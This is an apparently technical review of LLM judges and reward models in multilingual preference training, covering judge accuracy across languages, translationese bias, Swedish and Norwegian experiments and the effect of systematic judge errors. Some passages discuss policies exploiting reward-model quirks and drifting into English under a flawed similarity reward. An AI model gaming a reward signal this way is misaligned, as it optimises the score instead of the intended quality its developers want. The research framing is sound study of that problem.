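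*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) takes the same idea further. Its method breaks a judgement into criteria that apply in any language and trains a small additional module, on English labels alone, to turn the answers to those criteria into a verdict. The paper reports that the module also works in other languages without any labels in them. Whitehouse and colleagues studied 47 language varieties and found that detailed grading guidelines helped LLM judges considerably, but the judges still did worse than human annotators. Those guidelines concerned native-like quality, which is harder for a disfluent judge to assess than most of Samuel and colleagues' criteria. The judges in the 47-variety study also did better when they compared two answers directly, whereas the Norwegian judges graded one answer at a time.

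Finally, the judge has to score each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt describes the scale, from "terrible" at 1 to "excellent" at 10, and the worked examples show it in use. If two answers are both good and the judge can't tell which has the better Norwegian phrasing, it can give both an 8.

A coarse scale doesn't remove a consistent bias, though. Suppose a judge values a literal, English-sounding phrase a tenth of a point more than the natural one. After rounding to whole points, the two versions get the same score about nine times in ten, and the literal one scores a full point higher the rest of the time. Averaged over thousands of answers, its advantage is still a tenth of a point.

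### From English to Norwegian in fifty steps

The judge needs the least Norwegian to apply the rule that an English reply can score at most 2, because any of the eight models can easily tell English from Norwegian. The prompt states this rule near the beginning and repeats it in the criteria, the scoring guidelines and the final reminders.

The rule was necessary because the initial training on English conversations had made the policy tend to answer short Norwegian prompts in English. Suppose three of its eight answers to such a prompt are in English and get 2 points each, while the other five are in mediocre Norwegian and get 5 each. The mean is 3.875 and the standard deviation about 1.45, so each English answer has an advantage of −1.29 and each Norwegian answer has an advantage of +0.77. Training therefore makes the Norwegian answers more probable, even though they are mediocre.

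In the run with Mistral Large as judge, the fluency score rose from 87.5 to about 93 over the first 50 steps, in which the judge graded 51,200 replies. Samuel and colleagues attribute the rise to the disappearance of English replies, and its size is compatible with that explanation. If the Norwegian replies already averaged 93 at the start and the scorer gave English replies zero, the overall average would be 87.5 if 6 per cent of replies were in English. If the scorer gave English replies 40, the share would have to be about 10 per cent. The researchers don't report the actual share.

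The answers to the Eurovision request show how the content developed over the same period. By step 25, the policy had already stopped answering in English, and it wrote three short Norwegian sentences about countries choosing songs and the winner hosting the next contest. By step 50, it also named the European Broadcasting Union as the organiser and explained that juries and viewers vote. At step 75, it wrote three well-organised paragraphs, although the fluency score had already levelled off. The answer at step 100 was no better, and it wrongly gave the contest one semi-final instead of two.

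The early gain in fluency therefore doesn't show whether the judge could assess Norwegian phrasing, because the judge only had to identify the language of the text. In the earlier experiment with mathematics problems in Ukrainian, which had no such rule, one of the models switched almost entirely to English.

A reply in a related language would be harder to catch than one in English. The limit of 2 points applies only to English replies, and Danish looks so similar to Norwegian that a judge that knows both poorly might not notice the switch. The published samples from the policy contain no Danish, probably because NorMistral had seen so much Norwegian in pretraining. A team working on a language closely related to a larger one could use a separate program to check the language of each answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for Tibetan with a simple test of the characters, but a test for Danish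 would have to look at words and spelling.

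## How accurately judges rank answers in languages they know less well

All eight judges in the Norwegian experiment answered at least 86 per cent of the Norwegian reading questions correctly. For many languages, a team has to use a judge that understands the language less well. How well it must understand the language depends on how often it prefers the worse of two answers, and even more on whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

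### Which mistakes average out

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which a judge prefers the answer that people prefer. A judge that guesses is right half the time. To see what a given accuracy is worth in training, count each comparison as +1 if the judge is right and −1 if it is wrong. With accuracy p, the average signal per comparison is

m = p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time gives an average signal of 0.2, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 0.8. Individual results scatter around this average with a variance of 1 − m², which is 0.96 for the weaker judge and 0.36 for the better one. Over n independent comparisons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

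√n · m / √(1 − m²)

The better judge reaches a ratio of 4 after 9 comparisons. The weaker judge needs 384, about 43 times as many.

A team may be able to make up for low accuracy with more comparisons, because a model can make them at little cost. Eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs, so the scores for the 128 prompts in one of Samuel and colleagues' training steps rank up to 3,584 pairs, though pairs that share an answer are not independent. If the judge's mistakes are random, low accuracy slows training but doesn't turn it in the wrong direction.

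Ranking accuracy alone cannot distinguish a judge that makes random mistakes from one that makes systematic mistakes. Suppose two judges each rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly. If a correct ranking counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a judge that errs at random has an average signal of 0.6 for every kind of answer. The other judge takes idioms literally and is always wrong when the better answer contains an idiom, which happens in a fifth of pairs, and always right otherwise. Its signal is −1 for the pairs with idioms and +1 for the rest, however many comparisons it makes. A policy trained with this second judge learns to avoid idioms while getting better at everything else.

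Accuracy also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. Suppose a judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The judge then picks the better answer 92 per cent of the time when their true quality differs by two points, but only 64 per cent of the time when it differs by half a point. Test collections often pair a good answer with a clearly flawed one, whereas eight answers by one policy to one prompt are probably close in quality. A judge is therefore likely to be less accurate during training than on these tests.

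### Accuracy in different languages

Much of the evidence comes from RewardBench, a collection of English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In 2024, M-RewardBench extended it to 22 more languages. Another 2024 benchmark, MM-Eval, also measures how reliable judges are across languages, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

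In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used their own translations of RewardBench into four languages to test two reward models that only give scores (the first two in the table) and two that generate text.

| Ranking accuracy (%) | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 71.5 | 69.6 |
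| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Self-Taught Llama 70B | 90.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

All four lost between 14 and 21 points from English to Chinese. By the formula above, GPT-4o would need about five times as many comparisons in Chinese as in English for an equally clear signal. But few languages have more training text than Chinese, so poor understanding is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Translation may have blurred the difference between some pairs of answers or introduced faults into the better answer.

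Results on text that was not translated for the test support this suspicion. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) checked an older judge, PaLM-2-L, against people's ratings of summaries in six languages. The judge ranked pairs correctly 73 to 74 per cent of the time in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, and 78 per cent of the time in Vietnamese. Accuracy didn't fall with distance from English, though summaries are a narrower task than the RewardBench prompts and there were few pairs outside English.

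More recently, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges and four scalar reward models on M-RewardBench in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. In ordinary chat and safety, accuracy often exceeded 90 per cent across the 23 languages. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ranked 93 per cent of the safety pairs correctly in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. It would need a little more than twice as many comparisons in Ukrainian as in English, which is a modest increase. The scores in Hong and colleagues' table are lower partly because they also include difficult chat and reasoning.

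None of these results comes from a language with very little text. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the languages in M-RewardBench counts as low-resource. Its own benchmark, for judges that assess answers about images, adds Bengali and Kazakh. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' test of four Indian languages, GPT-4o agreed with native speakers least in Bengali. *mR3* says that many language models still struggle to reason coherently in low-resource languages.

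There is also little research on LLM judges in such languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the titles and abstracts of a large archive of language-technology papers. About 650 mentioned LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of the 49 used a model to assess outputs. One paper the survey excluded had avoided LLM judges because they were unreliable in low-resource languages.

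### The same answer in several languages

Some mistakes show up even without human labels. If a judge sees the same item in several translations, its verdict should stay the same. Researchers often measure this with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of verdict pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance-level agreement.

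In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge. Its best kappa was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. If half the verdicts are yes, a kappa of 0.54 means two translations of an item get the same verdict 77 per cent of the time. If translation hasn't changed the right answer, one of the two verdicts is wrong in the other 23 per cent of cases, so the judge's average error rate is at least 11.5 per cent. Aya Expanse, a model fine-tuned on multilingual data, did no better, which suggests that such training doesn't automatically produce a good multilingual judge.

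A consistent judge can still be wrong in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports one judge's accuracy and consistency on six datasets. The judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult knowledge questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but only 56 per cent of its verdicts were right. On XStoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending for a story, 74 per cent were right, with a kappa of 0.24. Taking a vote across several languages raised accuracy by about one point on four datasets and lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. Voting only removes mistakes that the judge makes in a minority of the languages.

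Zhou and colleagues found a more regular kind of inconsistency when they had each judge score identical content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges' average scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher for the highest-scoring languages than for the lowest-scoring ones. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic usually came near the top, and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. For the scalar reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores. Two newer LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

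Such a shift is harmful when someone applies a single cut-off to all languages. One safety prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. Skywork-LLaMA-8B correctly gave a higher score to the answer that challenged this premise in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a cut-off between these scores would have blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through. Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because both rankings were right.

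A constant shift in scores is harmless in the Norwegian method as long as all the answers to a prompt are in Norwegian. If the policy answers one prompt in two languages, however, the shift can determine which language scores higher. Inflated scores for smaller languages would help move a policy from English to Norwegian, but they could also reward it for drifting into another small language.

Some of the inconsistency also varies from item to item within a language, so it can change which of two answers wins. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the scores with a fixed offset for each language, the gaps between languages in how many answers passed a common threshold shrank by 61 per cent on average. About 19 per cent of the remaining variation in scores came from particular items that scored unusually high or low in particular languages.

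Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable the whole answer was under the reward model's underlying language model. Languages with more improbable answers got higher scores, but language still affected scores after they controlled for uncertainty. Within a single language, however, less probable chat answers usually scored lower. A reward model might therefore favour wording that its underlying model makes probable, which would be a systematic error if that model writes badly. But longer answers are also less probable as a whole, so a preference for short answers would produce the same pattern.

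The rankings in this study are based on the original English preference labels, which the researchers assumed also apply to the translations. No native speakers scored the answers for comparison, and nobody measured how well the judges write the 23 languages.

### Reward models trained in another language

Benchmark accuracy matters here only if it leads to better policies. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on human ratings in one language and using it to improve a policy in another. For summarisation, they tested every combination of German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each reward model started from a model that had learned to summarise in the reward model's own language. Each policy first learned to summarise in the target language, then trained on the reward model's scores for its own summaries.

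Self-reported native or advanced speakers compared the English and Spanish results with those of the policy before this training, judging 250 pairs for each combination. The table also shows how often each reward model correctly classified a summary as good or bad.

| Language of the reward model | Accuracy on English summaries | Win rate, English policy | Accuracy on Spanish summaries | Win rate, Spanish policy |
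|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.8% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 67.4% | 61.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.7% | 58.7% | 72.3% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 61.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 64.6% | 63.3% | 68.5% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.7% | 66.2% | 68.6% | 64.7% |

Every reward model improved both policies. In each target language, four of the five foreign reward models had a higher win rate than the native one. With 250 pairs, chance can move a win rate by about six points either way, so these leads are not reliable. The improvements over the starting policy are reliable, and they show that a reward model can be useful in a language in which it was trained on no ratings.

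The accuracies look poor, since always choosing the more common label would be right 59.5 per cent of the time in English and 63.1 per cent in Spanish. They are also a weak guide to which reward model trains the best policy. The Spanish reward model was the most accurate on Spanish summaries, but the policy trained with it had the second-lowest win rate in Spanish. Across all six target languages, Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and training success, with a rank correlation of 0.1.

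One reason may be that the labels are unreliable. Two people who compare English summaries from this collection agree only 63 per cent of the time. If one summary in each pair really is better and both people err independently, each is right about 75 per cent of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with a single rater only that often. A judge with a measured accuracy in the sixties can therefore be right considerably more often than its score suggests.

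Another reason, Wu and colleagues suggest, is that a policy can learn to exploit the quirks of a reward model that shares its language. A Spanish policy can raise its score by using words that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it gains little if a Turkish reward model overrates certain Turkish words. They found some support for this idea by predicting each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65 per cent of the variation when the reward model worked in its own language and 63 per cent in another, a difference too small to be conclusive.

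For dialogue, they found training on scores ineffective, so they concentrated on having a reward model choose the best of 64 answers. Here very low accuracy did seem to matter. The English, Spanish and Russian reward models ranked 68.4, 65.4 and 56.6 per cent of English pairs correctly. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the answers they chose beat an ordinary answer 62.9, 59.1 and 53.4 per cent of the time. Human judges compared only the English and Spanish reward models, and the Spanish one did better in English, at 71.4 against 67.6 per cent, but with 100 pairs each the difference could easily be chance.

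The instructions for the summary comparisons were to judge overall quality and to put clarity above correct grammar. The human results therefore show that the summaries got better, but not whether the language stayed natural. All six languages also have plenty of training text. Wu and colleagues did not measure how well the models the reward models were built on could write English or Spanish.

Hong and colleagues' results favoured English reward models even more. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models with three billion parameters on each version. On average, the models trained on the English originals ranked answers in the other languages 2.6 to 6 points more accurately than the models trained on the translations into those languages.

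The comparison doesn't show that English preference data are better than native data, because the target-language data were translations. The English reward models were also much weaker on ordinary Chinese chat, where they were right only 54.7 and 58.7 per cent of the time, against 68.7 and 69.8 per cent for the Chinese ones. This doesn't show in their averages because they did better than the Chinese models on reasoning, a category that includes programming and mathematics, where an answer's quality depends less on its language.

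To test the effect on training, Hong and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 write four answers to each prompt. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In Spanish, Italian and Korean, the English reward model led to policies as good as or better than those from the target-language reward model, and the two tied in Chinese. An OpenAI model judged the results, so we don't know what native speakers would have preferred. The researchers did not measure how well their reward models' base models write the four languages.

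Another 2024 paper, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* by Dang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025), it translated only the prompts for its preference data, which avoids translated answers. It compared DPO with a method that, like Samuel and colleagues' program, scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites Dang and colleagues' finding that such training also improves a policy in languages left out of the training.

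### Using a model's English to guide its other languages

Later methods don't use a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a model that has already learned English preferences through DPO to score answers in other languages. The score is based on how much more probable preference training has made an answer, the same kind of score that Razin and colleagues analysed.

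The score comes from the model's probabilities, but it measures only how much learning English preferences changed them, so it doesn't reward a phrase just because the model was already likely to produce it. A clumsy Spanish phrase gains only if that training made it more likely.

In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) compared this method with two of their own. They wanted to reward answers close in meaning to the model's English answers, so they measured how similar each answer's internal representation was, on average, to those of ten English answers. They took these representations from the middle of the network, where texts with the same meaning tend to have similar ones whatever their language. They then trained the model for two rounds on pairs of answers chosen by this reward. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with GPT-4-Turbo's.

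| Share of wins against GPT-4-Turbo | English | Average of Spanish, Russian, German and French (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Scores from English preferences, round 1 | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| Scores from English preferences, round 2 | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Similarity to English answers, round 1 | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| Similarity to English answers, round 2 | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| Similarity with a language check, round 1 | 26.0% | 17.1% |
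| Similarity with a language check, round 2 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The plain similarity reward makes a systematic error. It gives a high score to an English reply to a Spanish question because the reply has almost the same meaning as the other English answers. It repeats this mistake for every prompt, so after two rounds the policy hardly ever won in the four other languages. More training data would have made the problem worse.

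Tran and colleagues fixed it by also looking at the network's last layer, where representations depend more on language. They measured whether an answer was closer to typical text in the target language or to typical English text, and reduced the reward for answers closer to English. This check requires much less understanding than judging quality, yet adding it led to a clear improvement instead of collapse. The Norwegian judge's limit of 2 points for English replies has the same purpose.

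With the check, their method did better on average across all five languages than using scores from English preferences. In the four languages other than English, the two methods did equally well. GPT-4 was the only judge of these answers, and all four languages have plenty of training text, so the experiment supports using English preferences for Spanish or German but leaves open how well they work for a language such as Basque.

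Yang and colleagues also relied on English, but without scoring answers. They had Llama 3 8B answer each prompt in English and translate its answer, and assumed the translation was better than the answer it wrote directly in the other language. GPT-4 checked this assumption on 100 pairs per language. The table compares its verdicts with the results of one round of training, which GPT-4 also judged.

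| Language | Assumption correct | Wins after training | Losses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 57% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| French | 60% | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| German | 70% | 69.2% | 11.6% |
| Russian | 74% | 70.9% | 9.4% |

Gains were larger where preferences were more accurate, as we would expect from the signal arithmetic. But Llama 3 also started out much worse in German and Russian, where its direct answers scored 4.7 and 2.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 in Spanish. Those scores were low partly because it sometimes replied in the wrong language. It therefore had more room to improve in German and Russian, and its mistakes were easier to spot.

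In Spanish, the assumption may have been little better than guessing, since chance could produce 57 correct pairs out of 100. The policy still improved, but the gain may not have come from the preferences, because the training also directly raised the probability of the translated answers, much as fine-tuning does. This teaches the policy to write like a translation, which would worry a team that cares about fluency. Yang and colleagues measured how well the model answered in each language, but GPT-4 scored the answers for overall quality, so the scores don't show how natural the text was.

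### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

A team can try to give less weight to comparisons on which a judge is uncertain. Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the pairs and 55 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average signal, the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, is 0.45. If the team could identify and discard the doubtful half, the remaining pairs would give as clear a signal as a mixed set about six times as large. Counting the discarded pairs, the team would need a third as many comparisons in total as it would if it kept them all.

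Pokharel and colleagues tried to do something similar for preference training in several languages. Their method, CAPO, adds a term to the loss that depends on the policy's own confidence in each pair. With ℓ_w for the log-probability of the preferred answer and ℓ_l for that of the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( β · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + α · ℓ_w / ℓ_l )

According to the paper, the added ratio grows when the policy clearly favours the preferred answer, and keeps the policy from learning too much from uncertain pairs. However, log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio as printed shrinks instead. If ℓ_w is −20 and ℓ_l is −40, the policy favours the preferred answer and the ratio is 0.5. If the values are swapped, the policy favours the rejected answer and the ratio is 2. The printed formula therefore mainly makes the policy learn less from pairs where its ranking disagrees with the label. This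 would help where the labels were wrong but hold the policy back where they were right.

The preference data came from human editors, who had corrected machine translations from English into eight languages. The researchers treated each corrected version as better than the original and trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 100 pairs per language. On separate pairs of the same kind, the trained policy scored the corrected version higher more often than a policy trained with DPO did, by 16 per cent on average. On a chat benchmark in seven languages, GPT-4-Turbo gave it an average of 7.40 out of 10, against 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 before training, though its score in German fell from 7.43 to 7.07. The other tests relied on GPT-4o or on fixed rules, so no native speakers assessed the trained policy's answers. The training also used no separate judge whose writing could be measured.

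With an LLM judge, a team can measure doubt more directly by collecting several verdicts on the same answer and checking how much they differ. Zhou and colleagues collected five verdicts per answer to study uncertainty. In training, averaging the verdicts would reduce random error, and the team could give less weight to comparisons where the verdicts vary widely. But a judge that takes an idiom literally may do so all five times. The verdicts would then agree, and a method that weights comparisons by agreement would give the mistake full weight.

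## When the judge must assess the naturalness of the language

NorMistral's judges could ignore phrasing without doing harm because the model already wrote good Norwegian. A less fluent policy improves its phrasing only if more natural text earns higher scores, so the judge's ability to distinguish natural from unnatural text matters.

### Blind judges and biased judges

A judge can be blind to phrasing, or it can be biased towards translationese and give literal versions higher scores. The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how much this difference matters. Suppose a policy can put the same content in natural or translated-sounding words, and chooses the translated-sounding words with probability p. Let b be the judge's bias, meaning how much higher it scores the translated-sounding version on average. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/β),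 so the new share of translated-sounding answers is

q = p · e^(b/β) / (p · e^(b/β) + 1 − p)

If the policy starts at 10 per cent and the bias equals β, the numerator is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 and q is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.9), or about 23 per cent. With a bias of 3β, the numerator is 2.01 and q is about 69 per cent. The table also covers a policy that already sounds translated 60 per cent of the time, and judges that favour the natural phrasing.

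| Judge's average preference | Policy that starts at 10% | Policy that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural phrasing, by 3β | 0.6% | 7% |
| Natural phrasing, by β | 4% | 36% |
| None (blind judge) | 10% | 60% |
| Translated-sounding phrasing, by β | 23% | 80% |
| Translated-sounding phrasing, by 3β | 69% | 97% |

A blind judge is good enough for the policy that starts at 10 per cent, but it leaves most of the other policy's answers sounding translated. Only a judge with some preference for natural phrasing can improve that policy. The preference doesn't have to be strong or consistent, because b is an average. If a judge gives the natural version an extra point one time in ten, its average preference is 0.1 points, which equals β when β is 0.1. A slight preference for translationese has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Real training usually stops before it reaches these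 shares, so they show the direction and possible size of the effect, not a forecast.

Samuel and colleagues' program also divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which can enlarge a small bias. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes this problem for a reward that depends partly on length. When all the answers in a group do the task equally well, the division makes small differences in length affect the advantages as much as large ones would. The same should happen with a judge's taste. Suppose eight answers are equally good, two of them sound translated, and the judge gives those two an extra 0.2 points. Their advantages are +1.73 and those of the other six are −0.58, the same as if the bias had been two points. If half the answers had deserved a 9 and half a 6, the same bias would have changed the advantages by only about 0.13. The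 judge's taste therefore probably has more effect late in training, when a policy's answers to a prompt are more often equally good.

### Six hundred Swedish subtitles

To check in advance whether its judge is blind or biased in Swedish, a team can use the test that Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann built in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*. Unlike Kunz's earlier tests, it includes the English originals and the lines before them, and it is free to use.

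A native Swedish speaker collected 600 sentences from English film and television subtitles that an OPUS translation program had rendered in unnatural Swedish, and wrote a better translation of each. For "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, OPUS wrote "Stackars lilla sak", although Swedish uses "sak" only for objects. The human version is "Din stackare". Some of the faults also change the meaning, so the pairs don't test style alone. For example, OPUS turned "this dope watch" into a drug watch.

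The researchers measured which version each of 16 models gave a higher probability, averaged over the tokens in the sentence. In one setup, they gave the model only the Swedish. In the others, they prompted it to translate the English sentence, which appeared either alone or after up to ten preceding lines. They also compared the human versions with translations by GPT-5.

| Share of pairs in which the human version was more probable (%) | Against OPUS, no English | Against OPUS, with English | Against OPUS, with English and ten lines before it | Against GPT-5, no English | Against GPT-5, with English |
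|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 49.8 | 39.3 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 30.7 |
| AI Sweden Llama 3 8B, base | 56.7 | 43.0 | 50.7 | 44.5 | 34.2 |
| AI Sweden Llama 3 8B, chat | 52.8 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 43.5 | 30.7 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, base | 48.3 | 33.7 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 30.2 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, chat | 49.2 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 29.0 |
| EuroLLM 9B, base | 49.7 | 41.3 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 25.8 |
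| EuroLLM 9B, chat | 51.0 | 38.8 | 47.0 | 40.8 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M, base | 47.3 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 45.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M, chat | 49.5 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 49.7 | 36.5 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat | 46.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 52.5 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 54.8 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 55.3 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 31.8 |
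| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 58.3 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 46.3 | 29.7 |

Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann conclude that the models are biased towards machine translation. For OPUS, this fits the results better when the models were given the English sentence than when they weren't. Without it, 12 of the 16 models were within four points of 50, which is about as far as chance can move a figure with 600 pairs, and the other four favoured the human version. Most of these models seem to barely distinguish the two versions on average, although an average near 50 could also hide preferences that cancel out.

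When the prompt included the English sentence, every model assigned a higher probability to the OPUS version in most pairs. The average share of pairs in which the human version was more probable fell from 51.2 to 39.3 per cent (arithmetic). Adding preceding lines raised that share, probably because they made the speaker's meaning clearer, but with ten lines only two models got back above 50 per cent.

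The annotators had also labelled the faults in the OPUS translations, and the researchers used these labels to analyse the best model from each family. In pairs marked as direct translations, these three models favoured OPUS 37 to 45 per cent of the time without the English, and 54 to 71 per cent with the English and ten preceding lines. Missing words were easier to recognise. Without the English, the models favoured OPUS in only 19 to 32 per cent of pairs with this fault.

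The GPT-5 comparisons are harder to interpret because GPT-5 often translated well, so a model that scores its version higher than the human one may be right. An annotator found GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40 per cent of cases and better in another 6 per cent.

Against OPUS, the larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, and AI Sweden's additional training on Scandinavian text raised the base Llama's score from 47.8 to 56.7 per cent. A large judge trained on a lot of Swedish text may therefore assess naturalness better than these results suggest. The largest model tested here had 12 billion parameters, while five of the eight Norwegian judges had more than 30 billion.

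### What judges choose

The probability of a sentence is not a judge's score. Several other studies looked at scores and choices directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave LLM judges two versions of the same text in 30 languages. One was the original, which a person had written or carefully translated. For the other, the researchers ran the original through a translation program and back again. The two differed in length by at most 5 per cent, and each judge saw them in both orders. Counting only the pairs in which the judge chose the same text both times, the measure of bias is

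S = verdicts for the machine version / all consistent verdicts

A judge that always picks the original has an S of 0, and one that guesses has an S of about 0.5. Only values above 0.5 show that a judge prefers translationese overall, since a rise from 0 towards 0.5 could mean that it no longer notices the difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o has little bias in languages with a lot of text and clearly more in those with little. They describe this as a preference for translated text, but an increase alone doesn't show one. The judges they fine-tuned themselves had average S values from about 0.03 to 0.42, so those judges chose the original more often than not.

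The mistakes still follow a pattern. The machine version won more often when its internal representation was closer than the original's to that of English text, and when the model could predict it more easily from an English translation. A judge could therefore prefer natural text on average and still reward the phrases that sound most like English.

The experiment labels text as unnatural based on how it was made, not on native speakers' judgments. Translated text does not always resemble English. In one of the paper's Chinese examples, the machine version replaces the everyday word for "is" with a literary one. The result sounds stilted, but an English speaker would have no reason to prefer it.

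Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained a judge that separates traces of translation from the rest of its internal representation and bases its verdict only on the rest. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced S by 80, 56 and 75 per cent on three datasets. The eight-billion-parameter version also ranked 91.4 per cent of pairs correctly on M-RewardBench, against 88.6 per cent for an mR3 judge built from the same model and trained on the same data. Evidently, training can remove much of a judge's preference for translationese without making it worse at judging content. The researchers did not use this judge to train a policy.

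In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers generally preferred human literary translations, but an evaluation method that uses an LLM judge gave machine translations a higher average score (0.996, versus 0.920 for human ones). Its scores for individual passages had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the readers' preferences, and the correlations for three variants of other automatic metrics ranged from −0.08 to −0.32. These correlations are slightly below the zero expected from scores unrelated to the readers' preferences.

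Idioms should reveal such a bias most clearly. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes a simple test for it. A short text contains three idioms, and the researchers prepare versions in which none, one, two or all three have a literal translation. In Italian, for example, someone who visits "once in a blue moon" comes "una volta in una luna blu", which preserves the colour of the moon but not the meaning. For scorers that give better translations more points, the result is

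PR = average score of fully literal versions / average score of fully idiomatic versions

A scorer that cannot tell literal translations from idiomatic ones gets 1, and one that rates literal translations higher gets more than 1. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that automatic quality metrics favour literal renderings of idioms, and that LLM judges may penalise creative solutions in literary texts. A team could run the same test on its judge before training, with a few dozen idioms and help from one native speaker.

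Models can sometimes improve literal phrasing in their own translations that they would accept in someone else's. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations by people and language models in 54 languages. The models translated more literally than the people, though recent models came much closer. When the models revised their own translations, each version was less literal than the last. But when they edited human drafts, they tolerated literal phrasing that professional translators would have prioritized changing. A judge also reads text that someone else wrote, so its own best writing may be a poor guide to what it notices.

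### Could an English reference answer bias the judge?

Samuel and colleagues' judge sees an English reference answer next to the Norwegian answer. If English text makes literal Swedish more probable, the reference might also make a judge more generous to literal Norwegian. This is an inference, because the Swedish study measured how probable sentences were, not how a judge scored them, and its prompts asked for a translation. The Norwegian policy never sees the reference, so it isn't translating it and may answer quite differently.

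The judges in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study favoured text that was easy to predict from English, which gives the inference some support. A reference containing "for sale" would make "være for salg" easier to predict. If a judge mistook this predictability for clarity, it could give the answer a higher mark for style. The instruction to compare the answer with the reference might strengthen the effect.

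The Norwegian results are evidence against a large bias. All eight judges were given English references, and the policies trained with them scored between 92.1 and 94.2 for fluency. The fluency scorer was trained to give lower scores to sentences that had been translated into English and back, so the scores should have dropped if the policies had become much more literal. But NorMistral probably wrote few literal phrases before training. If it chose a literal phrase 1 per cent of the time, a bias equal to β would raise the share only to 2.7 per cent, which the scorer could easily fail to detect. The same bias would take a less fluent policy from 30 to 54 per cent.

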